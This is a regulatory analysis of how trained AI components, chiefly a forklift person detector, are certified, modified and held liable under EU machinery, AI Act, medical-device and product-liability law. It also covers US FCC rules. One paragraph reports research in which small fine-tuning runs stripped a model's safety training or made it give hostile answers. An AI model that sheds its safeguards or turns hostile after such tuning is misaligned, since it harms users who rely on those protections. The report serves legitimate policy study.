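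If the person detector is high-risk, the truck maker would be in the same position, and its own assessment would supply the missing starting point. That assessment would have to cover a particular version of the model with a particular prompt, settings and tools. Schnurr lists revised prompts and added tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks, so after the assessment the truck maker should treat a new prompt much like a retrained model. Giving the model access to the truck's speed control would be an even bigger change, because a wrong answer could then change the truck's speed as well as fail to stop it.

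It is less clear what happens when nobody decides on the new purpose. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some people in the personnel department start using to compare job candidates. It is uncertain whether this makes the company a provider under Article 25(1)(c). A system that plans and uses tools by itself might also end up performing a high-risk task without any employee choosing it.

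The AI Act also regulates the general-purpose model itself, separately from the systems built on it. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

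If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other models it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The Commission chose a relative criterion because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the model multiplied by the number of training examples. If a company further trains all the weights of the same model, their number cancels out:

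computation for modification / original computation ≈ new examples / original examples

The company therefore passes the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many examples as the original developer did, which very few companies will do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that they then have to document only the modification.

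Much smaller changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, write that modifications far below the threshold can change a model's risks, and report that people had raised this with the Commission before it published the guidelines.

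The Commission's criterion determines who has to write documentation about the model. It was never meant to show whether old safety tests still apply, and using it for that would be a serious mistake.

Endal and colleagues also describe how two companies classified themselves. One sells a platform of GPT-4 chatbots, adding prompts and access to customers' documents. The other, Unique AI, connects existing models to prompts and databases for banks and insurers. Both concluded that they had not become providers of a general-purpose model, and Unique AI drew on a law firm's opinion. These are the companies' own conclusions, not an authority's. Both had also excluded high-risk uses, which the truck maker can't do.

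Responsibility for modifications below the threshold is uncertain too. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible even for changes someone else made. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the original provider's own later changes never create a new model under the guidelines. A supplier can therefore change a model considerably without changing its legal identity, so a truck maker that tested the old version cannot rely on that identity to tell whether its tests still apply.

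The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Schnurr still cited them as the relevant test in June 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines. The Act itself changed in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament keeps up to date. The Commission has also warned that its approach to modifiers may change as the technology develops.

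### Many small updates

A series of updates can each be too small to matter and still add up to a different detector. Suppose the detector's certificate allows any update that raises the miss rate by no more than 5 percent of its current value. Starting from 0.29 percent, the first update could raise it to 0.30 percent, which nobody would notice. After 20 such updates the rate could be

0.29 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 0.77 percent

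Testing each update against the previous one is almost useless here. In a test with 3,000 people, the original detector would miss about 8.7 on average and the first update about 9.1. Chance alone causes much larger differences than that. The twentieth update would miss about 23, so a comparison with the original would reveal the problem.

The FCC rightly judges Class I and Class II changes against the characteristics reported at the original certification, so a series of small changes can't take a radio far from what was certified without the maker having to file new results. The FCC also forbids Class III software changes in any device that has already had a Class II change, which prevents a maker from adding new radio software to hardware that is already worse than the version the FCC first approved. An equivalent rule for the detector would be to refuse a retrained model under the old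 certificate once the maker has moved the detector to a cheaper chip.

EU law is less definite. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to companies' costs. Orrick found that the guidelines on general-purpose models don't specify whether successive modifications are added together for the one-third criterion, and advises companies to keep a running total in case they are.

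Different kinds of update can also interact. A threshold of 0.5 may suit the original model, but if compression lowers the model's scores for people in dim light, the same threshold will miss more of them. The maker might then lower the threshold to 0.4, which is within the approved range, and cause so many false alarms that a customer asks for a new camera driver with brighter images. Each change is reasonable on its own, but nobody has tested them together. The FDA addresses this by requiring companies to assess planned modifications together, but the requirement doesn't cover changes they didn't foresee.

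If every version is compared with the original on the same test set, the test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a detector that falls slightly short of the standard has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the maker submits 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Developers also learn about the test's contents from each failure, even if they never see the images. A certification body that allows frequent updates therefore has to keep collecting new images of people in warehouses and keep them secret. It also has to run the original detector on the new images, so that it can tell whether a lower score comes from a worse detector or a harder test.

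## What the law lets a certified AI component do

The closest legal counterpart to the FCC's approval of radio modules is in the EU's rules for machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and covers complete machines and safety components sold separately. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that follows workplace safety, gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date. The text first published in 2023 gave 14 January.

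### One outside assessment for a detector sold separately

Most machine makers may assess their own products by examining the risks, compiling technical documentation and signing a declaration that the machine meets the requirements. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, they must also involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by an EU country to carry out such assessments. Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other is machines with embedded systems of this kind, where those systems "have not been placed independently on the market". This category covers only those systems within the machine.

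Assume for now that the person detector counts as self-evolving. A company that sells it to truck makers needs a notified body, and so does a truck maker that develops a detector for its own trucks. But if the truck maker buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed, the second category does not cover the truck, because somebody has placed the detector on the market independently. Under Recital 54, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a machine likewise should not need outside certification again solely because it contains a system whose safety component has already had an outside assessment. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but this one agrees with the annex, which is binding.

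A truck maker can therefore avoid an outside assessment of this function by buying a certified detector. It may still need a notified body if the truck raises the driver to the upper shelves, because Annex I also lists devices for lifting people who could fall more than 3 metres, and these trucks may count. An ordinary forklift is in none of the listed categories, so its maker can do the whole assessment itself.

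The detector company can choose among three procedures. In a type-examination, the procedure most like a radio approval, the notified body examines the design, and the company then makes sure that every unit matches it. The body can instead approve the company's quality system or check each unit separately. In all three cases, the notified body's number follows the CE mark on the product, so the truck maker can see that an outside body was involved. The number identifies the body but not the model version, so it is less useful than an FCC identification number.

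The Regulation's definition of a *safety component* includes software, so a company could sell the trained model without a camera. The component must perform a safety function, endanger people if it fails, and be sold independently. The product must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A forklift with a driver works without a person detector. A driverless truck that also steers by the same camera is a harder case, because it may be unable to move without that camera.

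### What the truck maker must still do

Buying a certified detector doesn't reduce the truck maker's responsibility for the truck. The maker has to assess the risks of the whole machine, including how its components depend on each other, foreseeable misuse, and software updates the maker already expects. It must first remove or minimise hazards through the design, then add protective devices, and finally warn users about what remains. For example, lowering the top speed comes first, adding a person detector second, and putting a warning in the manual last.

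The truck maker then compiles the technical documentation, which it must keep for at least ten years, and signs the EU declaration of conformity. By signing, it takes responsibility for the compliance of the complete truck, including the detector. If it later has reason to think that the truck does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the truck.

The Machinery Regulation therefore falls somewhere between the two radio systems. A certificate for the part spares the integrator a procedure, as in the United States, but the integrator still declares that the whole product complies, as under EU radio law.

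The Regulation is less clear than the FCC's rules about what happens when an integrator departs from a component's conditions. A product has to be safe when "properly installed and maintained" and used as intended. The assessment of a detector therefore doesn't cover one mounted at the wrong height, and the truck maker's declaration may be false. But no provision clearly requires a notified body to assess the truck, and nobody outside the company checks the mounting before the truck goes on sale.

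That is a real weakness because a detector's performance depends heavily on its host. A notified body that assesses a truck maker's own detector examines it as part of a known truck, but if the truck maker buys the detector, the notified body may never see the two together. Integrators with the least experience of trained models are the most likely to buy, so the exemption saves them the most work.

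### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

All of this assumes that a person detector falls within Part A, which is uncertain for a frozen model. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and its recitals support both readings.

Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model can no longer learn, which suggests that it is excluded. Elsewhere, the Regulation requires makers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour during its life, which also seems to mean learning after sale. But nobody programmed the detector's rule for recognising a person, so the detector doesn't fit the second half of the exclusion well. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by such systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen detector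 has at least the first two.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading, in which the rule covers systems that learned their behaviour, whether or not they are still learning. A frozen neural network in a safety function would then normally need an outside assessment. Intertek cites no authority for this reading and sells assurance services for AI, so its view is weak evidence of how regulators will decide. The broad reading fits the reasons for the rule, but the term "self-evolving" better supports the narrow one.

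Until harmonised standards cover AI, a maker of trained detectors sold separately will probably need a notified body on either reading. Part B of Annex I lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whether or not they learn. Their makers can do without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards addressing AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation.

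The answer matters much more for a truck maker that develops its own detector:

| Who makes the detector | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells it to truck makers | Notified body required | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant |
| A truck maker, for its own forklifts | Notified body required, for the detector only | The truck maker can assess it without a notified body |

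The second row follows because an in-house detector is not a product on the market, and an ordinary forklift is not in Annex I. On the narrow reading, a specialist with thousands of test images would need an outside assessment, while a truck maker training its first model would not. That result would be strange, which gives the broad reading some practical support.

Official guidance has not resolved the question. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and one of its drafting groups deals with AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from a company that sells compliance software, the Commission published chapters on cybersecurity, seats, vibration and overhead power lines in autumn 2026. In October, the drafting group had not yet fully approved the AI draft. The notified bodies have also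 written a recommendation sheet on the two machine-learning categories, which is listed in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A cautious detector company would ask a notified body before choosing a procedure, and could in any case choose a type-examination under Part B.

### Machinery's place in the AI Act

The AI Act adds a second set of requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk if the relevant product law requires an outside conformity assessment and the system is either a safety component or itself a regulated product.

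The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these rules on 27 July 2026. It defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. Unlike the Machinery Regulation's definition, it doesn't require the component to be on sale separately. A system that only improves convenience, performance or quality control in ways unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If trucks rely on the company's detector to stop, it is a safety component even if the company advertises it as a convenience for drivers.

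Under the omnibus, an outside assessment no longer counts toward classifying a product's AI as high-risk if the product needs the assessment only because it uses the radio spectrum, and that use doesn't affect health or safety. Adding a Wi-Fi module to a truck therefore won't change the legal status of its person detector.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For products under Section B, such as aircraft and cars, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product law has to supply the requirements. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so most of the high-risk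 rules will not apply to it directly.

The Commission must now write the missing requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A detector company that gets its certificate in early 2027 will have it before the Commission has written the AI-specific requirements for machines, and may have to provide more evidence in 2028.

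Makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime. IBF Solutions reports that the EU's Official Journal published its first reference to one, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026. This standard covers companies' quality management systems, not the performance of individual models.

The omnibus gives makers of products still under Section A another reason to certify early and then change nothing. If a company has put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A maker whose old model misses too many people could therefore face new duties if it replaces that model with a better one.

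### The dispute over double assessment

Machine makers wanted machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope because they expected to have to show compliance twice, under two laws with different definitions, standards and authorities. They argued that the Machinery Regulation already requires a risk assessment, technical documentation and, for safety functions that use machine learning, a notified body, so a second set of similar documents would cost money without making any machine safer. The cost matters because an estimated 98 percent of the industry's companies are small or medium-sized, according to the regulation's recitals.

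The EU largely accepted this case. Parliament adopted the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer will "in principle" no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

Consumer groups reply that the two laws address different risks. Machinery law developed around crushing, cutting and electric shock, while the AI Act deals with unrepresentative training data and models that become less accurate in use. The groups also fear that separate AI rules for each industry would be inconsistent, and that some would be weaker. This affects households as well as factories, because people buy lawnmowers and other machines for their homes.

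The phrase "double assessment" overstates the old problem. For products under Section A, the AI Act makes its requirements part of the assessment under the product law, so the maker follows one procedure and can often use one notified body. Machine makers would have faced something closer to one assessment against two sets of requirements. The omnibus also expressly states that adding a high-risk AI safety component does not by itself require makers of Section A products to choose an outside assessment, if the product law lets them assess the product themselves.

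But the consumer groups' fear of a gap is only partly justified. The AI Act's rules for products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway, so the move itself causes no delay if the Commission meets its deadline. How much protection is lost depends on what the Commission writes, but the list of AI Act provisions that the new machinery rules must reflect already leaves out Article 25, which governs what a component supplier must tell an integrator.

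The move also makes it harder to use one certificate in many products. A lift maker could buy the same person detector to stop doors from closing on people. Lifts remain under Section A, so the lift maker would have to comply with the AI Act directly, and the Machinery Regulation's exemption for already assessed components would not help it. Both customers could use the detector's test results, but its legal status would differ between the truck and the lift.

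### Part of a product, even when sold alone

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, two months before machinery moved. The guidelines give an example almost identical to the fenced robot cell, in which a vision system that detects people and stops or slows the robot to prevent injury is a safety component.

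The draft guidelines also interpret "failure" broadly enough to cover the ways a trained model can go wrong. Failures include late answers, gradual loss of performance and wrong outputs such as false negatives, whether they come from a fault in the product or from outside influences. A detector that misses someone in dim light has therefore failed under the guidelines, although the car standard ISO 26262 may not cover such a miss.

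The draft is less encouraging about selling components separately. Under it, a safety component of a regulated product should be evaluated "as part of the product's overall safety assessment", even if a company also sells it independently. A separate certificate for the detector still seems to have some value, because an overall assessment of a lift can include it as evidence and concentrate on the mounting, the doors and the response to a missed person. The draft does not require the assessor to repeat the detector's own tests.

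It is also unclear which description fits a detector sold separately. Under the same draft, an AI system is a product in its own right if a company sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and a product law covers it directly. A person detector for machines meets all three conditions, and such a component is assessed separately under the Machinery Regulation. For trucks, the Regulation's text is the better guide because it is binding and specifically covers this case.

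The draft treats AI systems in both parts of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I as high-risk, even if the maker can avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. A separately sold person detector is in Part B, if not Part A, so its maker would have to meet whatever AI requirements the Commission adds in 2028, whether or not a frozen model counts as "self-evolving".

These points could still change. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft also needs correcting because it still discusses machinery as a Section A product.

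### Modules and combinations in medicine

Medical-device law covers reused software in more detail. Under EU guidance on medical software, a program can consist of several modules, only some of which have a medical purpose. A hospital system might contain one module for billing and another that warns staff when a patient deteriorates. Only the warning module needs a CE mark as a medical device. The manufacturer must define the boundary between the modules and describe their interfaces. If the medical module works with other modules or equipment, the whole combination must be safe and must not impair the medical module's performance.

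Article 22 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets out when a company can combine CE-marked devices without a new assessment of the combination. Suppose a company wants to sell a bedside monitor with another company's warning software, and both already have CE marks. It can sell them as a system if the combination is compatible with their intended purposes and stays within the limits of use their manufacturers specified. It must sign a statement that it has checked that the devices are compatible with each other according to the manufacturers' instructions, given users the relevant information, and applied suitable internal checks to the work of combining them.

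If one of the products lacks a CE mark, or the combination doesn't fit the products' original purposes, the law treats the system as a new device. The company takes on the duties of a manufacturer and must put the system through the usual conformity assessment. This rule is closer to the FCC's model than anything in the Machinery Regulation is, because it expressly links the exemption to the component makers' limits. An equivalent rule for machines could require a truck maker to sign a statement about the camera's height, the truck's speed and the lighting. A maker that couldn't sign would have to send the truck to a notified body.

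Article 22 is a limited precedent because it suits finished devices that work together. A manufacturer that builds purchased software into a new device under its own name must have the whole device assessed. Article 22 also relies on the company that combines the devices to check their compatibility correctly. That check can go out of date even when every product keeps its CE mark, as with the four hospital systems that worked together until one vendor updated its risk score.

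The FDA does not issue certificates for off-the-shelf software that carry over from one medical device to another. Its guidance on such software, last revised in 2023, covers generally available software whose life cycle the device maker cannot claim to control completely. The device maker remains responsible for the safety and effectiveness of the finished device. It must identify the software and its version, assess what could go wrong if the software fails, and test it as part of the device. For riskier devices, the FDA also expects evidence about how the supplier developed the software and how it will be maintained. If the device maker cannot obtain that evidence, the software may be unsuitable for the device.

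Suppliers can avoid handing their secrets to every customer by filing confidential information with the FDA in a *master file* and allowing device makers to refer to it in their own applications. FDA reviewers consult the file when they examine a device that depends on it, but the agency does not approve the file itself. A detector company could benefit from a similar arrangement, since its training data and test images may be its most valuable property. Each integrator would still need a review but wouldn't have to collect the evidence again.

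### What a supplier must disclose

An integrator can keep to a component's limits only if it knows them. Article 25 of the AI Act deals with this, and the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website gives the amended text (*Article 25*). The article does not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of the machinery rules, so the lift maker is the better example here. For the same reason, the article's rules on modified systems, including the rule on a changed purpose, are of limited use for trucks.

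Under Article 25(3), the maker of a Section A product becomes the *provider* of a high-risk safety component if it sells the component with the product under its own name. The provider has to show that the component complies with the AI Act. The lift maker is therefore the provider of a detector it did not train, and it needs the detector company's data, test results and documentation to show compliance.

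Article 25(4) requires the two companies to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the lift maker needs to comply fully, in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art. The companies work out the details themselves, though the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. A small lift maker could struggle to get good terms from a large supplier.

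Article 25(2) is more specific but covers a different situation, in which another company becomes the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifying the system or changing its purpose. The original company then stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation. The original company is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

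This list may not apply to a lift maker that only buys and installs a detector, because it depends on the events in Article 25(1), while ordinary integration falls under paragraph 3. It would be sensible to copy the list into the agreement under paragraph 4 and add the miss rate for each tested condition. Companies that breach paragraph 2 or 4 now risk the same fines as for other high-risk obligations, which IBF Solutions puts at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

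The duty to sign an agreement does not apply to companies or people who make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. A university that publishes a person detector under such a licence therefore does not have to sign an agreement with the lift maker or provide a test report or list of weaknesses. This is reasonable, since few universities would publish models if every download created legal duties. But the lift maker has to produce any missing evidence itself, which may cost more than buying a commercial detector.

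For trucks, the disclosure duties come from the Machinery Regulation, which treats the detector company as a manufacturer with its own obligations. The company must supply instructions and inform users about the risks that remain because of shortcomings in its protective measures. For example, it must tell them if the detector often misses people who kneel. It must also be able to tell authorities for ten years which businesses it supplied, which makes a recall practical. The Regulation lets national authorities demand source code where they need it to check compliance, but it doesn't give truck makers that right. A truck maker that wants to test the model itself has to negotiate for access.

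### Who answers when the truck hits someone

The rules on who compensates a person injured by a product are separate from the product safety law that determines what companies may sell. They are set out in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, which EU member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. The injured person still has to prove the injury, a defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

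If a manufacturer has a defective component built into its product and the component makes the product defective, the Directive makes both that manufacturer and the component's manufacturer liable. A worker injured by a truck with such a component can claim the full amount from either company, without first working out which was more at fault. The company that pays can then try to recover money from the other. The Directive covers injuries at work, but not damage to property used only professionally, such as a warehouse pallet.

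Suppose first that the model itself is faulty. The detector company releases an update that misses a quarter of the people who kneel in good light, although its certificate specifies a much lower miss rate. The Machinery Regulation requires both companies to correct the problem, and both are liable to an injured worker. The truck maker can't defend itself by producing the detector's certificate, because the Directive doesn't exempt companies that relied on one. The truck maker should be able to recover its costs from the detector company, unless it has waived that right in a contract. The Directive allows such a waiver for small companies that supply software.

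Liability is harder to assign when a miss falls within the certified rate. If the detector is certified to miss 0.29 percent of people in the listed conditions and does exactly that, it may not be defective. The truck could still be defective if its maker relied on the detector alone, without lowering the speed or adding a second sensor. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. An honest miss rate therefore protects both the detector company and the people near the truck, because it shows the truck maker what it must plan for.

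If the truck maker installs the camera incorrectly, most of the responsibility shifts to the truck maker. Suppose the instructions limit the camera's height to 2 metres and the truck maker mounts it at 2.5 metres, where a raised load hides part of the aisle. The detector company can use the same defence about the design of the finished product. Its position is weaker if the instructions were hard to understand, since courts consider a product's instructions in deciding whether it is defective. If the warehouse moved the camera after buying the truck, it may be at fault as the employer under national law. But if the truck was also defective, the employer's mistake does not reduce what the truck maker owes the injured worker.

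In the third case, the detector company knows that reflective clothing at night makes its model miss people, but leaves this out of the instructions. The truck maker follows every stated condition and sells its trucks to a warehouse with a night shift. An injured worker can still claim from either company, but the truck maker has a strong case for recovering the money from the detector company, which failed to disclose a remaining risk. Once the worker presents a plausible claim, a court can order the detector company to hand over relevant evidence, such as its test results, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

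The company cannot defend itself simply by saying that it did not know about the problem. The Directive's defence for undiscoverable defects applies only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, and EU countries can restrict the defence. Researchers have published tests in which cars failed to brake at night for a mannequin with reflective strips, so a detector company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness.

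The outcome would be different if the truck maker had downloaded the model from a university that publishes it free of charge and outside any commercial activity. The Directive would not apply to the university, but the truck maker would still be liable for defects in the free software it built into its trucks. It would have to compensate the worker for harm caused by a limit that nobody had a duty to tell it about, and it would have no claim under the Directive against the people who trained the model.

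## What a certificate for an AI component would have to say

Much of the truck maker's trouble comes from limits nobody told it about, and a certificate is the obvious place to state them. Testing bodies already certify sensors that detect people, and some have begun to certify AI. Their certificates show which entries engineers have settled and which are still missing for a trained model.

### What testing bodies have certified so far

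The best template is the certificate for ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair that detects people and objects around robots by timing echoes. exida, a certification company and EU notified body, certified it in June 2026. exida's two-page *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) lists the exact hardware and software versions, makes the safety manual a mandatory part of the certification, and sets a date for the next surveillance audit. It rates the sensor for use up to SIL 2, the second of four levels on an industrial scale of reliability, and prohibits its use in safety functions with a higher rating. Integrators must still calculate the failure rate of the whole safety function, including every other product in it.

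According to the certificate, ADAR fails dangerously 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or about once in 760 years of continuous operation. This figure counts hardware faults that the sensor's own diagnostics don't catch. An integrator can learn a lot about ADAR from it because, as Sonair's chief executive Knut Sandven explains in Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, an echo either comes back within a defined window or it doesn't. The same figure would be much less informative for a trained detector. The one on the warehouse truck in the earlier example misses somebody about every second shift even when nothing is broken, so its certificate would need both a hardware failure rate and a miss rate.

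Sandven would keep AI out of the safety function, and advises robot makers to run the certified sensor independently of any AI perception. At least one company, the Czech firm Invanta, does use AI in a safety function. It sells a camera sensor with a neural network that, according to the website Brno Region, distinguishes people from material. A forklift can collect goods from a production line without stopping it, but the line stops if the driver gets off and walks into the danger zone. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the sensor had obtained SIL 1 certification, and called it the first of its kind in the world. The announcement doesn't name the certifying body or give a miss rate, so a truck maker can't tell from it how the assessors dealt with people the sensor fails to detect.

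Assessors have little guidance on AI components. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, point out that the established machinery standards assume a system that engineers can specify completely and that always gives the same output for the same input. Their camera system for recognising authorised people reached 97 percent accuracy, but only with a small group of people in one unchanging place.

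In the car industry, several certificates under ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, cover companies' procedures. *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (SGS, 2025) describes one held by the Chinese carmaker Geely, and TÜV Rheinland certified the management processes of Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker, in August 2026. *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports that the first product certificate under the specification went to Synopsys, a chip-design company. A detector company could therefore ask for either a process or a product certificate, and a truck maker should check which kind it is looking at.

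UL Solutions certifies many kinds of AI-based products under UL 3115, a set of requirements that it published in October 2025 and can revise faster than a full standard. It announced that its testing and assessments would cover properties such as robustness, privacy, fairness and security. In UL Solutions' interview *Building Trust in AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that the company was delivering these services "entirely through document review", but also that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", so it isn't entirely clear what an assessor does. A document review can reveal that a detector's maker never tested in dim light, but probably not that the maker labelled its dim images badly and got the miss rate wrong.

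The framework from the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA comes closer to what a detector needs. It sets minimum requirements according to risk and uses statistical tests on independent samples. According to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, the company's auditors have examined several AI systems in production.

### NVIDIA's inspection lab

NVIDIA, which supplies the chips and software that many robots use to run AI, has the most ambitious scheme for reusing safety evidence in robots. It also sells a set of safety hardware and software called Halos, and its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab examines how other companies have built Halos into their products. NVIDIA (2026) reported that the lab had more than 40 participating companies and that six certification bodies, including exida and TÜV Rheinland, recognise it as part of their own process. Another of the six, CertX, joined in July 2025 to recognise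 the lab's inspection reports, according to its parent company, SGS (2026).

The lab also examines documents. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, "Halos Certified" means that a product has passed a review of its design and supporting documentation, while final certification by an outside agency remains a separate assessment. The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, the US body that accredits the lab, shows that the lab checks these documents mostly against NVIDIA's own safety manuals, and against ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in safety functions.

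ANAB classifies NVIDIA's Halos lab as a "second party" body, a category for inspectors with their own interest in the products. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, only a body without such an interest can issue a certification, so a Halos certificate is closer to a business partner's approval. It can still be good evidence, because NVIDIA's engineers presumably know better than anyone how an integrator can misuse their chips. ANAB (2026) describes the inspections as a foundation for future certification.

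Much of the news about the lab is about plans. The lidar maker Hesai (2026) announced that it had joined the lab and "will evaluate" its sensors there. Agility intends to put the safety software and AI components of its humanoid robot, Digit, through the lab before final certification. In June 2026 TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting NVIDIA's own robotics computer and software to see whether they were ready for certification. An integrator can't rely on any of these announcements the way it could rely on exida's certificate for ADAR.

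According to All About Circuits, the scheme should save work by having the lab assess the common Halos elements in advance. Each manufacturer then has its own integration inspected and takes the result to a certification body. This resembles the FCC's limited approvals more than its full ones, since someone has to inspect every host. That is probably the right choice for a trained detector.

### Certificates that software can check

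A reader can't tell from a paper certificate whether the product still matches it. Researchers have been working on *dynamic* certification schemes to solve this problem since about 2012, when online services began combining other companies' services each time they ran. In these schemes, software infers the properties of the combination from the certificates of its parts, and verifies those properties again whenever a part changes.

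Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior*, argue that existing schemes don't suit trained models because they test only a system's interfaces. They propose examining the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. For each one, the certifier specifies a property, the thing that should have it, and how to collect evidence. They tried this on a malware detector that should resist attempts to deceive it. The training data passed because a check found no samples that an attacker might have planted. The training process failed because the developers had used only one of two required techniques for making the model harder to fool. Separate verdicts show developers what to fix, which a single "fail" wouldn't. How to combine certificates for systems made of many such models remains an open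 problem.

A dynamic certificate for the person detector could rely on automatic checks every morning that the camera runs the certified model at the certified angle, and could be suspended automatically if the light fell below the permitted level. These checks couldn't verify the miss rate, because someone would have to establish where the people actually were.

Zhao's proposal for combining safety claims includes a format that a truck's computer could read. Each claim is a record with six fields: an identifier for the property, a description in words, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. In Zhao's example, an image classifier keeps 85 percent accuracy under a specified attack, and the context lists the type of model, the dataset and the software version. The evidence field contains a *hash* of the model, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters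 the file. Zhao also lets one claim depend on others, so a system may count as "truthful" only while separate records confirm the accuracy of its data and the quality of its searches.

With the same format, a truck could be programmed not to start if the model's hash didn't match the certificate. The claim "detects people in dim light" could depend on a record that the lamp works. But a precise record can still contain a wrong number, and two detector companies can mean different things by "dim". Somebody would have to define the terms before software could compare the claims.

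### A certificate for the person detector

The model certificate below adds the entries that a trained detector needs to the ones exida used for ADAR. The numbers are invented.

| Entry | What the certificate says | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Camera hardware 1.3; software 4.2, including image processing; hash of the model | An unannounced replacement |
| Claim | Reports a person up to 5 m away within 0.3 s, apart from the misses listed below | A vague promise of "safe" detection |
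| Misses in good light | 10 of 10,000 people (0.1%; upper limit 0.17%) | An average that hides weak conditions |
| Misses in dim light, plain clothing | 60 of 3,000 people (2%; upper limit 2.5%) | The same |
| Misses in dim light, reflective clothing | 50 of 1,000 people (5%; upper limit 6.3%) | The same |
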